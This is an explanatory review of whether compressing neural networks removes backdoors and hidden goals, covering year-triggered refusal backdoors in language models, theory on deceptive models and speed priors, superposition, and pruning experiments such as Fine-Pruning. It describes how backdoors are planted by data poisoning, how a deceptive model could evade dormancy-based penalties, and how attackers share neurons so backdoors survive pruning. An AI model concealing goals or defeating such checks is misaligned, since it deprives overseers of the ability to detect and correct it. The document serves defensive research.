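# Pruning and Compression as Tests of Whether Hidden Goals Occupy Separate Network Capacity

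## Hidden behaviours, spare capacity and what compression does to a network

A neural network can have a behaviour that never appears in ordinary use. Somebody may have planted it by tampering with the training data, or training may have produced it unintentionally. Engineers routinely shrink trained networks so that they run faster or fit on smaller machines, often with little damage to performance on the intended task. This raises the question of whether shrinking a network would also remove a hidden behaviour.

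That depends on where the behaviour sits. Large networks tend to have spare capacity, meaning parts that the intended task does not need and that could hold something else. If a hidden behaviour lives in those parts, a cut that spares the intended task could take it out, and the person doing the cutting would not have to know what the behaviour was. If it runs on the machinery that also produces the model's normal answers, no such cut exists. (A theoretical argument also bears on this: if training has a speed prior, a tendency to favour solutions that need less computation, it should disfavour concealed goals, because keeping one up takes extra work.)

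### A model that waits for a date

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a set of roughly 800 compromised models, including chat models that refuse harmful requests but comply when the prompt contains the phrase "the year is 2027". They attached "the year is 2026" to the clean prompts, so these models had to learn the particular year rather than respond to any date.

Such a model has a backdoor, a behaviour that someone put in during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature. That feature, here the phrase about 2027, is the trigger. The resulting behaviour, here answering a request the model would otherwise refuse, is the payload. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses two numbers to describe a backdoored model. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload, and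 it is near 100 percent for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model gets right, and a stealthy backdoor leaves it unchanged.

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. For their refusal backdoors, Hughes and colleagues paired harmful requests with compliant answers when the trigger was present and with refusals when it was absent. They added some ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general ability. In most of their models, the poisoned examples made up a tenth of the mixture.

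A hidden goal is broader than a backdoor. It is an objective that shapes a model's behaviour in some situations but does not show in ordinary training or testing. The date model could have one without any poisoning, if training left it with an objective its developers would have corrected had they seen it. It would behave well as long as its inputs looked like training, and a late date would be one of several signs that training was over. This model and the backdoored one might be indistinguishable on the one test anyone thought to run. But the backdoored model responds to a phrase, while the model with the hidden goal might also respond to a news item from 2027 or a prompt that reads like a real customer's, and what it did next would depend on the opportunity.

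The survey *AI Deception* (2025) makes much the same distinction between deception that someone programs in, as with a backdoor, and deception that emerges by itself. The second kind comes from imitating data, from a badly specified reward, or from a goal that suited the training situations but goes wrong outside them.

Some cases fall in between. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20 percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but when the remark mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned. The researchers put in the poisonous recipes, but the model developed this trigger in training without anyone choosing it or including bad answers about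 boredom.

Most experiments on compression and hidden behaviour use planted backdoors, because a researcher who knows the trigger can measure the behaviour before and after compression. However, *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) points out that installing a behaviour by demonstration does not show whether it would arise by accident. Backdoors may also mislead researchers about capacity. A few neurons could detect a trigger phrase, whereas pursuing a goal would presumably draw on the general knowledge and planning that the model uses for everything else. If that guess is right, backdoors could make hidden behaviour look easier to remove than it is.

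### Three ways to shrink a network

Pruning sets individual weights in a trained network to zero, or deletes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. Deleting a whole unit removes everything that unit did, wanted or not. Pruning single weights is more selective, since a neuron can lose some of its inputs and keep the rest. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pruning single weights needs special hardware to bring a practical benefit, while pruning whole units can harm accuracy.

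The engineer also has to decide what to prune first, and one criterion is activity. The engineer runs ordinary inputs through the network, records how strongly each neuron responds on average, and deletes those that respond least. This removes dormant neurons, which are inactive or nearly so on ordinary inputs. These neurons are where one would look for a backdoor in spare capacity, and Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) built a defence against backdoors on this pruning rule in *Fine-Pruning*.

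Another rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero regardless of their inputs. This can go wrong when inputs differ in size. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and its input is usually around 0.1, while another weight is 0.2 and its input is usually around 10. The first contributes about 0.05 to the neuron and the second about 2, but magnitude pruning removes the second because the weight itself is smaller.

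Wanda, the method that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed, repairs this by multiplying the two quantities. The score of the weight that connects input *j* to output *i* is

S*ᵢⱼ* = |W*ᵢⱼ*| × ‖X*ⱼ*‖

where |W*ᵢⱼ*| is the size of the weight and ‖X*ⱼ*‖ is the overall strength of input *j* across a small sample of text, the calibration data. Sun and colleagues used 128 sequences of ordinary web text. Wanda then removes the lowest-scoring weights feeding each output neuron, comparing them only with one another. What it removes is whatever contributes little on the calibration text. That has a consequence for the date model. If some internal signal is silent unless the prompt contains the trigger, and the calibration text does not contain it, then every weight that reads the signal scores close to zero and is among the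 first to go.

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it at lower precision, rounding it to one of 256 values at 8 bits or one of 16 at 4 bits. Because rounding removes fine differences, it might be expected to erase a behaviour that late training added through tiny adjustments. The first evidence for this came from unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget something. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that 4-bit rounding undid the forgetting, while 8-bit rounding mostly did not. In the paper's illustration, a weight has to move by more than 12.5 units to change its 4-bit value, compared with 0.78 units at 8 bits.

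Small weight changes can, however, survive rounding, because weights sit at different positions between the permitted values. If training shifts many weights by a tenth of the gap between those values, roughly one in ten crosses a rounding boundary and jumps by the whole gap, so the average change is roughly preserved. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (2026) makes this point and attributes the earlier losses to the training software, which stored weights so coarsely that 83 to 95 percent of them never moved. So when a behaviour vanishes at 4 bits, the cause may be how it was trained, and the result may reveal little about where the behaviour is located in the network.

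Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and no weights are copied to it from the teacher. It often learns from what *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls the teacher's "softened" outputs, in which the runner-up answers keep some of the probability. Distillation therefore removes anything that the teacher's outputs do not reveal on the prompts used for the transfer. If no prompt mentions 2027, the student is never trained on examples of the payload, though the teacher's ordinary answers may still carry some trace of it.

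### Separate parts or shared parts

A behaviour is separable if someone can remove it with little loss of the intended behaviour, and shared if removing it always causes a comparable loss. These are the two hypotheses about the date model, and they predict different results from cutting its capacity.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early study of backdoors in image classifiers, helps illustrate the separable hypothesis. An attacker who could choose the architecture would add a second network to the classifier that only detects the trigger, and a final layer that lets this network override the classifier when the trigger appears. Attackers usually can't do this because the customer specifies the architecture, so one network has to do both jobs. The separable hypothesis is that training still builds something like the second network inside the classifier. Gu and colleagues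 found some support for this in a classifier of handwritten digits, where a few first-layer filters appeared to detect only the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues give a reason to expect this in language models. Training on varied text spreads general abilities redundantly over many components, whereas a backdoor comes from a narrow signal late in training and may end up in a small circuit of its own. If so, the hidden behaviour should disappear first as the model shrinks. This could happen because the backdoor occupies spare capacity and the pruning rule targets idle parts. But it could also happen because the backdoor is brittle, whether or not it occupies spare capacity. If it has no backup for any missing piece, almost any damage would disable it early.

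Under the shared hypothesis, training builds the hidden behaviour from parts the network already uses. Answering a harmful request takes grammar, facts and the ability to follow instructions. The model had all of these before it was poisoned, and the backdoor might only slightly change how existing parts respond. Liu and colleagues showed that such sharing is possible by deliberately forcing the clean and backdoored behaviours onto the same neurons. If the hypothesis is right, pruning should degrade the hidden and intended behaviours together, and removing the hidden behaviour this way would also ruin the intended one.

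A mixed case may be the most realistic. The network has to learn to recognise the trigger, which might need new parts, but it can often already carry out the payload. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models that switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. Information about the phrase came together early, between 7.5 and 25 percent of the way through the layers. But three to six of the ten attention heads that mattered most to the triggered switch were also among the ten that mattered most to ordinary text in the new language. In later work on the same family of models, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, found internal features that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but turning them off had little effect on the switch.

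In the mixed case, the outcome depends on which part the pruning happens to remove. If it removes the recogniser, the hidden behaviour stops and the model keeps its abilities, as the separable hypothesis predicts, even though everything the payload needs is still in the network.

### Measuring what survives

Comparing experiments requires knowing what share of the hidden behaviour and what share of the intended ability remain after compression. The raw attack success rate is a poor measure of the first, because some models produce the payload without the trigger. One model in *ToxScreen*, built on Google's Gemma-3-12B, complied with 79 percent of harmful requests with the trigger and 45 percent without it. If compression left it complying with 45 percent either way, the trigger would no longer have any effect, but dividing the raw rates (45 by 79) would give a backdoor survival of 57 percent.

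So let T be the payload rate with the trigger and N the rate without it, and let T′ and N′ be the same rates after compression. Then

H = (T′ − N′) / (T − N)

is the share of the hidden behaviour that remains. Test scores need a similar correction, because a ruined model still gets some answers right by luck. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, Hughes and colleagues put chance at 0.24. If S is the score before compression, S′ the score after and C the chance score, then

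U = (S′ − C) / (S − C)

is the share of intended ability that remains. Both start at 1. A behaviour counts as separable when H falls well before U does.

The numbers below are invented. They show the date model under increasingly heavy pruning in two hypothetical cases, one where its backdoor is separable and one where it is shared. Random guessing would score 0.25 on the test.

| Weights removed | Test score | U | Separable: payload with / without trigger | H | Shared: payload with / without trigger | H |
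|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.65 | 1.00 | 92% / 2% | 1.00 | 92% / 2% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.95 | 38% / 2% | 0.40 | 88% / 2% | 0.96 |
| 40% | 0.61 | 0.90 | 11% / 2% | 0.10 | 83% / 2% | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 5% / 5% | 0.00 | 50% / 5% | 0.50 |

In the row for 40 percent, ability above chance has dropped from 0.40 to 0.36, so U is 0.90 in both versions. The trigger's effect has dropped from 90 points to 9 if the backdoor is separable, giving an H of 0.10, but only to 81 if it is shared, giving an H of 0.90.

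Plotting H and U at every level of pruning gives a trade-off curve. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that separability is a property of the whole trade-off and that no single setting can establish it. For example, removing 90 percent of the invented model's weights would probably bring H near zero under either hypothesis, because little of the model would be left. As a control, Orgad and colleagues also applied their targeted pruning method to factual knowledge and could not separate it from the model's other abilities, so the method does not produce a favourable curve for every target.

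H reaches zero when T′ falls to N′, which is what a defender hopes for, but also when N′ rises to T′. In the second case, the model has started complying with harmful requests whatever the year, which makes it worse than before. Any report of an experiment should therefore give the raw rates alongside H.

U has a different weakness because its value depends on the test used. *UniComp* (2026) compared compression methods on several kinds of task and found that a version of Llama-3.1-8B pruned with Wanda kept 84 percent of its performance on knowledge questions but only 40 percent on reasoning. Suppose a payload relies on the same reasoning machinery and declines with it, to an H of 0.40. The payload would wrongly look separable if U were measured on the knowledge questions, and would correctly look shared if U were measured on the reasoning tests.

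## Theory: does a hidden behaviour need capacity of its own?

Shrinking a network can only expose a hidden behaviour if the behaviour requires extra capacity or computation. The usual argument that it does comes from writing on deceptive models, which pursue their own goal and behave well in training so that training does not change it. Such a model has to compute more than an honest one, because it must determine what its trainers want, whether they are watching, and what it would do if they were not. If training favours models that compute less, it should favour the honest model.

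### The cost of concealment

An anonymous forum post, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), makes the argument explicit by writing three models as short programs. All three use the same search routine to find the best action under a given goal, but they get the goal in different ways.

| Program | What it stores | What it works out on each input |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A goal close to the intended one | The best action for that goal |
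| Slow deceptive | A very simple goal of its own | That it must pass training first, what training rewards, and the best action for that |
| Fast deceptive | Both goals and a test for whether training is over | The result of the test, and the best action for whichever goal applies |

A deceptive version of the date model would be the fast kind, with the year as its test. This kind needs slightly more storage and computation than the honest program. The slow deceptive program could be shorter than the honest one, because a very simple goal may take less space to store than the intended goal. But it has to repeat its reasoning on every input, so whether it beats the honest program depends on how training weighs length against running time. The post's guess is that storing a useful fact generally takes fewer resources than rediscovering it by search. The evidence is chess software, where matching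 a few years of improved heuristics takes an exponential increase in computing power.

One commenter objected that in the programs a goal is simply added to a neutral search routine, when nobody knows how to train a network whose goals are separate from its thinking. The author replied that a goal made of many heuristics would take up even more space, which strengthens the case. This answers the objection for storage, but less so for running times, because that comparison relied on all three programs sharing one routine. The post also does not consider deceptive models that picked up a bad goal early in training and have protected it since.

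Carlsmith, a philosopher, discusses the same "speed costs" in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023) and tries to quantify them. A deceptive model has to decide to play along and must keep checking whether it is time to stop. It may also sabotage its developers' work in the meantime, which is harder. A spy on the Manhattan Project can pretend to be loyal by acting like every other employee, but has to act differently to sabotage the work.

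Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If deciding to play along takes ten of those steps, it uses about 0.1 percent of the available computation. But a deceptive model can have a simpler goal, which saves parameters. Carlsmith estimates that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of a trillion-parameter model, or 0.0001 percent. As a percentage, the extra computation is then a thousand times the saving. However, Carlsmith also thinks that both quantities could easily be too small to matter beside other variation in training, such as how early the developers stop. The extra computation would be smaller still if the model can do the extra reasoning in parallel with its ordinary work, or has a memory that saves it from deciding afresh each time.

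The most direct objection to the speed argument is older than either of these. In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a hidden agent. Evan Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that it could. Suppose a model faces tasks so varied that the fastest approach is to learn on the spot, by searching for a policy that suits the task and then running it. Pressure for speed acts on the search but not on the policy it finds, and a fast search may favour simple policies, some of which could be deceptive.

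Critics asked why the fastest program would search at all when it could store the right answers, or good heuristics, directly. Hubinger answered that with enough tasks, a table of answers becomes less efficient than a learning procedure. Another commenter noticed that the proof uses no property of deception, so any other trait could take its place. The proof therefore shows that speed pressure on a model need not carry over to whatever the model searches for, but it gives no reason to think deception is likely.

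### Networks that do the same arithmetic on every input

These arguments treat computation as something a program saves by doing less. A standard network has no such option. It runs a fixed number of layers, as *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* acknowledges, and it multiplies every weight by its input even when the input is zero. If the date model's recogniser stays silent on a prompt about 2026, the answer arrives no sooner. Training therefore gains no speed by getting rid of it. (Models that write out their reasoning are a partial exception. Every extra word costs another pass through the network, so a penalty on length does discourage scheming that happens in the text.)

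A fixed network has limited capacity, so a hidden behaviour may compete with ordinary ones for weights, neurons or layers. A neuron that detects a date may detect something else less well, and ten sequential steps of reasoning take up layers that the ordinary answer might need. A model could avoid repeating those steps by storing their conclusion, "do well in training", but Carlsmith points out that the stored conclusion would then occupy parameters much as a goal does. This competition matters only when capacity is scarce, so in a large network with plenty to spare, a hidden behaviour might barely affect the others. Pruning is a candidate test because it makes capacity scarce.

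Another argument for pruning does not depend on scarcity. *Training Trace Priors*, another forum post, argues that a deceptive model needs some machinery for deciding when to defect, and that this machinery never fires in training, since otherwise the trainers would notice. It therefore proposes penalising any part of a circuit whose output hardly ever changes during training. A follow-up, *training trace priors and speed priors*, explains how this differs from penalising depth to make the circuit faster. A circuit ten steps deep can contain an idle calculation nine steps deep. Removing that calculation would not make the circuit shallower, so a depth penalty leaves it in place, while a penalty on parts that never vary replaces it with a constant. Deleting dormant neurons applies roughly the same idea to a network after training.

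The replies to *Training Trace Priors* describe several ways a network could evade it. A network could have two mirrored halves, arranged so that every neuron fires on exactly half of all inputs, and discard the output of one half. That doubles the size of the network, so a penalty on size would catch it. It would take less extra capacity for the network to run something like an interpreter for an internal programming language. Different neurons would then check whether training is over from one input to the next, so no single neuron would look idle.

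A hidden behaviour may not need capacity of its own. A model that has only seen sums such as 1 + 3 and 2 + 5 might correctly answer 10 + 2 using the algorithm it already had, without activating any new part of the network. Deception could likewise be the output of the model's usual algorithm on an unusual input. This seems to be the most serious problem for pruning away a hidden goal, since such a goal probably relies on planning that the model already does.

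Another commenter suggested relying on weight decay, a standard training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so that weights that do not help with the task drift to zero. If that works, an accidental hidden behaviour in idle weights should fade before anybody prunes the network. Weight decay would not remove a planted backdoor, because training on the poisoned examples keeps reinforcing the weights that produce the payload. The hidden goals that survive ordinary training may therefore be mainly those that share weights with something useful, which is another reason to doubt that backdoors are a good guide to them.

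### What a class of functions can hold

The arguments so far are informal, but Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved exact conditions for planting a backdoor in a binary classifier. In their setting, an attacker poisons the training data by stamping a trigger on examples of one label and relabelling them as the other. The learner then picks, from a fixed class of functions, one that makes the fewest errors on the whole training set. The attacker succeeds if the chosen function is accurate on ordinary inputs and wrong on most stamped ones.

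The condition depends on a quantity they name memorization capacity. Let *h*\* be the correct classifier, *D* the distribution of ordinary inputs and *H* the class of functions. The memorization capacity is the largest number *k* for which there are *k* separate, non-empty sets of inputs X₁, …, X*ₖ* such that, however one assigns a label b*ᵢ* to each set, some function *f* in *H* satisfies

*f*(x) = b*ᵢ* for every x in X*ᵢ*, and Pr[*f*(x) = *h*\*(x)] = 1 for x drawn from *D*.

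Memorization capacity is the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that a class of models can label arbitrarily while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly. Manoj and Blum describe the idea as learning two classifiers in one.

Two theorems relate this capacity to backdoor attacks. If the capacity is at least 1, counting only sets that the attacker can produce by stamping inputs, a successful backdoor exists. The number of poisoned examples needed does not depend on the amount of clean data, so their share of the total can approach zero as the clean data grows. A capacity of *k* allows *k* different backdoors at once. If the capacity is zero, no backdoor attack of this kind can succeed.

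In a small example, each input consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*. On ordinary inputs, *b* is always 0, *a* lies between −1 and 1, and the correct label is the sign of *a*. The classifier computes w₁*a* + w₂*b* and outputs the sign of the result. The attacker's stamp sets *b* to 1.

With weights (1, 3) or (1, −3), an ordinary input gives *a*, which has the right sign. A stamped input gives *a* + 3 with the first weights, which is always positive, and *a* − 3 with the second, which is always negative. Stamped inputs can therefore be given either label while ordinary inputs are still labelled correctly, so the class has a capacity of at least 1 and a backdoor is possible. More generally, Manoj and Blum show that if inputs have *d* dimensions and ordinary data varies in only *s* of them, the capacity of linear classifiers is at least *d* − *s*.

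If *b* varies between −1 and 1 on ordinary inputs too, without affecting the correct label, weights of (1, 3) misclassify ordinary inputs such as *a* = −0.2, *b* = 0.5, which gives 1.3. Any other non-zero w₂ also misclassifies some ordinary inputs. The capacity is therefore zero, so the attacker cannot add a backdoor.

Later papers cite the result briefly. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), for example, summarises it as showing that excess memorization capacity is necessary for a backdoor. The summary is accurate, but the theorems concern which functions a class contains, and a network's weights can represent the same function in very different ways. The theorems therefore don't show that the backdoor must occupy the excess part of the trained network, although the summary is easy to read that way.

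Rewriting the example above shows this. Suppose the classifier receives the same information through two neurons, *u* = *a* + *b* and *v* = *a* − *b*, and computes 2*u* − *v*. This equals *a* + 3*b*, the same backdoored function with the same memorization capacity. In the original network, the weight on *b* has no effect on ordinary inputs. Wanda, the pruning rule that multiplies a weight's size by the strength of its input, gives that weight a score of zero and deletes it first, which removes the backdoor.

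In the rewritten network, u and v are equally active on ordinary inputs, so Wanda deletes the smaller weight, the one on v, leaving 2u. The network still classifies ordinary inputs correctly, and stamped inputs give 2(*a* + 1), which is still positive, so the whole backdoor survives the loss of half the weights. Deleting the weight on u instead leaves −v, which gets every ordinary input wrong and still labels stamped inputs positive. No deletion removes the backdoor while preserving the task, even though the function needed an extra dimension to hold the backdoor.

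### Superposition

Someone who knew about the rewriting could undo it, recover *a* and *b*, and remove the backdoor cleanly. Even that may be impossible in real networks, because they can represent more features than they have neurons, which is known as superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "written in French" or "mentions 2027", and researchers usually think of it as a direction in the space of neuron activities.

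In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that very small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained one to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, it stored the extra ones as well, in overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, because activity from one feature looks like faint activity from another. A nonlinear step can filter out most of this interference as long as few features are present at once.

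*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features share one neuron with little error. The neuron's output is positive for the first feature and negative for the second, so it represents both correctly unless they occur together and cancel. If each feature is independently present on 1 percent of inputs, they occur together on one input in 10,000. The total expected error is then 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for a neuron that represents one feature and ignores the other. If one of the features were a trigger that never appeared in ordinary use, sharing the neuron would cause no errors in ordinary use.

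The survey's next example shows what happens to a pruning test when three features share two neurons. A and B are ordinary features, and T is the trigger. Their directions lie 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and T is (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the network multiplies the neurons' activities by that feature's direction, adds the products, and sets any negative result to zero. This is exact when only one feature is present at a time. The table shows how strongly each feature still registers, when present alone, after different removals.

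| Removed | A | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First neuron | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Second neuron | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The direction of T | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Deleting the first neuron destroys A but leaves the trigger, T. Deleting the second weakens T and B equally and makes their activity identical, so the network can no longer respond to them differently. T has no neuron of its own, but it still needs capacity. Two neurons can represent only two features without overlap, so T, the third, fits only by overlapping slightly with the others.

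The last row shows the result of a more precise method, which removes the trigger's direction and leaves everything at right angles to it. This eliminates T and keeps both A and B at three quarters of their strength. A behaviour that looks shared when an engineer deletes neurons can therefore be fairly separable when someone finds the right direction.

A backdoor has to compute with features as well as store them, which is harder than storage alone, but the extra capacity it needs may still be small. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reviews constructions in which a layer of *d* neurons performs the computation of a sparse circuit with a width of about *d*^1.5, or roughly 30,000 for 1,000 neurons. Recognising a trigger phrase mostly means checking that several things are present together. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) finds that computing such a conjunction takes no more capacity than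 recovering its inputs when the layer is wide compared with the number of features active at once. In these idealised models, one more recogniser uses negligible capacity. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of their own results carries over to real networks.

### Predictions for a pruning experiment

If a hidden behaviour depends on parts of the network that are idle in training, deleting dormant neurons should reduce H, the surviving share of the hidden behaviour, to near zero while U, the surviving share of intended ability, stays close to 1. This assumes, as before, that the calibration text doesn't contain the trigger. It also assumes that the neurons or weights that recognise the trigger do little else.

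If the hidden behaviour and the intended task compete for capacity, H should follow a different curve. It should stay high through the early rounds of pruning, while the network still has room for both. Even when capacity runs short, deleting weights does not by itself favour the intended task over the hidden one. That would take further training on clean data. The speed argument, in the form that applies to fixed-size networks, is therefore a claim about pruning followed by retraining, or about networks that were small from the start, which a later section covers.

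Manoj and Blum's theorems settle the question only for extreme pruning. If pruning left so few usable weights that no setting of them could mislabel stamped inputs while labelling every ordinary input correctly, then a pruned network that still got every ordinary input right could not contain a backdoor. The theorems give no way to find that point in a language model, and real networks usually start making mistakes on ordinary inputs long before so few weights remain. Before that point, H can fall early or late, and an attacker who expects pruning can arrange for it to fall late, as the next section describes.

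Superposition suggests that H and U fall together when an engineer deletes neurons, and that H falls first when the engineer removes the right direction. But the result also depends on how U is tested. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, overlap starts among the less important features and reaches the most important ones last. A rarely used trigger might therefore share its neurons with other minor features, such as those for obscure facts, and pruning would destroy them together. If the test for U covered only common knowledge, it would miss the loss of those facts, and the backdoor would look separable.

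A failure to separate the two behaviours is harder to interpret than a success. In *Open question*, Christiano noted that if a hidden agent's workings are scrambled well enough, no efficient procedure can turn the circuit containing it into a smaller one that still solves the problem. Ordinary training has no evident reason to scramble anything, but pruning can fail even without scrambling. It missed the backdoor in the classifier that computed 2u − v because of the coordinates the classifier used, and a change of coordinates would have exposed the backdoor.

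## Pruning experiments on image and speech classifiers

The idea that backdoors occupy idle parts of a network goes back to an experiment by Gu and colleagues, who poisoned a network that detects American road signs so that a sticker the size of a Post-it note made it misread them. Unlike their digit classifier, this network showed no first-layer filters dedicated to the trigger, but its last convolutional layer contained three groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was present. (A convolutional layer slides small pattern detectors, called filters, across the image. In these studies, a "neuron" in such a layer usually means one whole filter.) Gu and colleagues suspected that the network built up its sticker detector over several layers because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles.

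They then tested whether these neurons affected the output. They amplified the neurons by multiplying the weights feeding into them, and adapted the network to Swedish signs by retraining only its final layers. Without amplification, the Swedish version read 61.6 percent of stickered signs correctly. This fell to 45.1 percent when the weights were multiplied by 20 and to 30.8 percent when they were multiplied by 100, so the neurons helped carry the backdoor. But accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, from 74.9 to 68.3 and then 59.4 percent. Either the neurons were slightly active on ordinary signs, or they were close enough to firing that the amplification activated them.

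### Deleting the quietest neurons

If a trigger works through neurons that ordinary inputs don't activate, a defender can find those neurons without knowing the trigger. Liu and colleagues tried this on three backdoors from earlier papers.

| Task | Trigger | Payload | Attack success before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising 1,283 faces | A particular pair of sunglasses | Names one chosen person | 99% | 0% |
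| Recognising spoken digits | A noise pattern | Reports the next digit up | 77% | 13% |
| Detecting traffic signs | A sticker | Reports any wrong type of sign | 98% | 35% |

The sign attack has no single target answer, so its success was measured as 1 − A′/A, where A′ is accuracy on signs with the sticker and A is accuracy on signs without it. If the sticker did not affect the network's answers, the score would be zero.

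The defender deletes neurons one by one, starting with those least active on clean inputs, and stops when accuracy has dropped by a set amount. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, because deleting neurons there changes the network's behavior more.

The pruning went through roughly three phases. It first removed neurons that were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, which changed neither accuracy nor attack success. It then removed neurons that were active only with the trigger, and attack success fell sharply while accuracy held. Finally, it removed neurons that were used for clean inputs, and accuracy began to fall. The sharp fall in attack success came after 68 to 82 percent of the layer's neurons had been removed, depending on the task. A defender cannot tell when this happens, because measuring attack success requires the trigger. The table therefore gives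 attack success when accuracy has fallen by about 4 percent, which a defender can measure.

For the speech network, random guessing would score 10 percent, so U, the surviving share of intended ability, was still about 0.95. H, the surviving share of the backdoor, was at most about 0.17. These numbers alone don't show that the backdoor used separate neurons, because a brittle backdoor could also fail early. However, Liu and colleagues also compared neuron activity on clean and triggered inputs in the face and speech networks, and found neurons that responded only to the trigger.

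### The same neurons can do both jobs

An attacker who expects this defence can get around it. Liu and colleagues made a second version of each network in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same small set of neurons. In the sign and speech networks, this set was 3 to 15 percent of the last convolutional layer. The new networks were about as accurate as the old ones, and only the sign backdoor became slightly less effective.

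Pruning no longer removed the backdoors without a large loss of accuracy. In the face network, attack success dropped only after accuracy had fallen below 23 percent. In the speech network, the two fell together. Reducing attack success to 13 percent now lowered accuracy by 55 percent instead of 4 percent, which gives a U of about 0.4. The sign network lost accuracy while its backdoor stayed effective.

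Liu and colleagues suggest two ways neurons could serve both purposes. A neuron's output varies in strength, so moderate activity could indicate an ordinary feature and strong activity the trigger. The trigger could also work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate. In either case, the separation in the original networks resulted from ordinary training, and a backdoor does not require it. This fits the theory, since memorization capacity limits which functions a network can represent but does not determine which weights encode a backdoor.

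### Does retraining tell them apart?

Fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean data, might also distinguish separate backdoors from shared ones. Liu and colleagues reasoned that training changes a neuron's weights only if some input activates it. Neurons that respond only to the trigger should therefore keep their weights during fine-tuning, so the backdoor should survive. If a backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task, fine-tuning should change those neurons' weights and weaken the backdoor.

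Their own results only partly support this. The table gives attack success as a fraction, and its starting values differ slightly from those in the pruning experiment.

| Task | Backdoor | Before | After fine-tuning | After pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Separate neurons | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Faces | Shared neurons | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Speech | Separate neurons | 0.770 | 0.435 | 0.020 |
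| Speech | Shared neurons | 0.780 | 0.520 | 0.000 |
| Traffic signs | Separate neurons | 0.991 | 0.921 | 0.288 |
| Traffic signs | Shared neurons | 0.899 | 0.419 | 0.366 |

The traffic-sign results fit the prediction well. Fine-tuning removed 7 percent of the separate backdoor's success and 53 percent of the shared one's. In the speech network the order was reversed, and the separate backdoor lost 44 percent while the shared one lost 33 percent. The face-network results do not distinguish the two because fine-tuning erased both, although the separate backdoor should have survived.

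One likely reason is that fine-tuning changes the whole network. A neuron that detects the trigger may keep its weights while earlier layers stop sending the signal that activates it, or later layers stop responding to its output. A neuron with low average activation may also fire on a few clean inputs, which is enough for training to change it. Resistance to fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor has separate neurons.

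Pruning followed by fine-tuning, which Liu and colleagues named fine-pruning, worked better than fine-tuning alone against the speech and traffic-sign backdoors. Both methods erased the face backdoors completely. Fine-pruning reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 percent. It is harder to interpret than pruning alone as evidence of where a backdoor sits, because the retraining also changes the neurons that remain.

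### Pruning by weight size gives the opposite result

In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) raised the same objection and studied pruning without clean training data. In one of their main experiments, they trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They poisoned 1 percent of the training images with a five-by-five-pixel patch in one corner, so that the network would assign any image with the patch to class 1. They then removed the smallest 20 percent of the weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, retrained the network on the same poisoned data, and repeated the cycle.

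Accuracy and attack success both held up until about 90 percent of the weights were pruned. Beyond 99 percent, accuracy collapsed first. After about 34 rounds, with 0.05 percent of the weights left, accuracy was 11.38 percent and the attack success rate was 94.49 percent. The backdoor seemed to outlast the intended ability here, whereas in the earlier experiments it had disappeared long before that ability did.

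Much of the difference probably comes from the pruning rule. Suppose one neuron detects the trigger through a weight of 2 on a signal that is zero in clean images. Another neuron helps with ordinary classification through a weight of 0.5 on a signal that is usually 1. Pruning by activity would delete the trigger neuron, and so would Wanda. Magnitude pruning would instead delete the useful neuron, because its weight is smaller.

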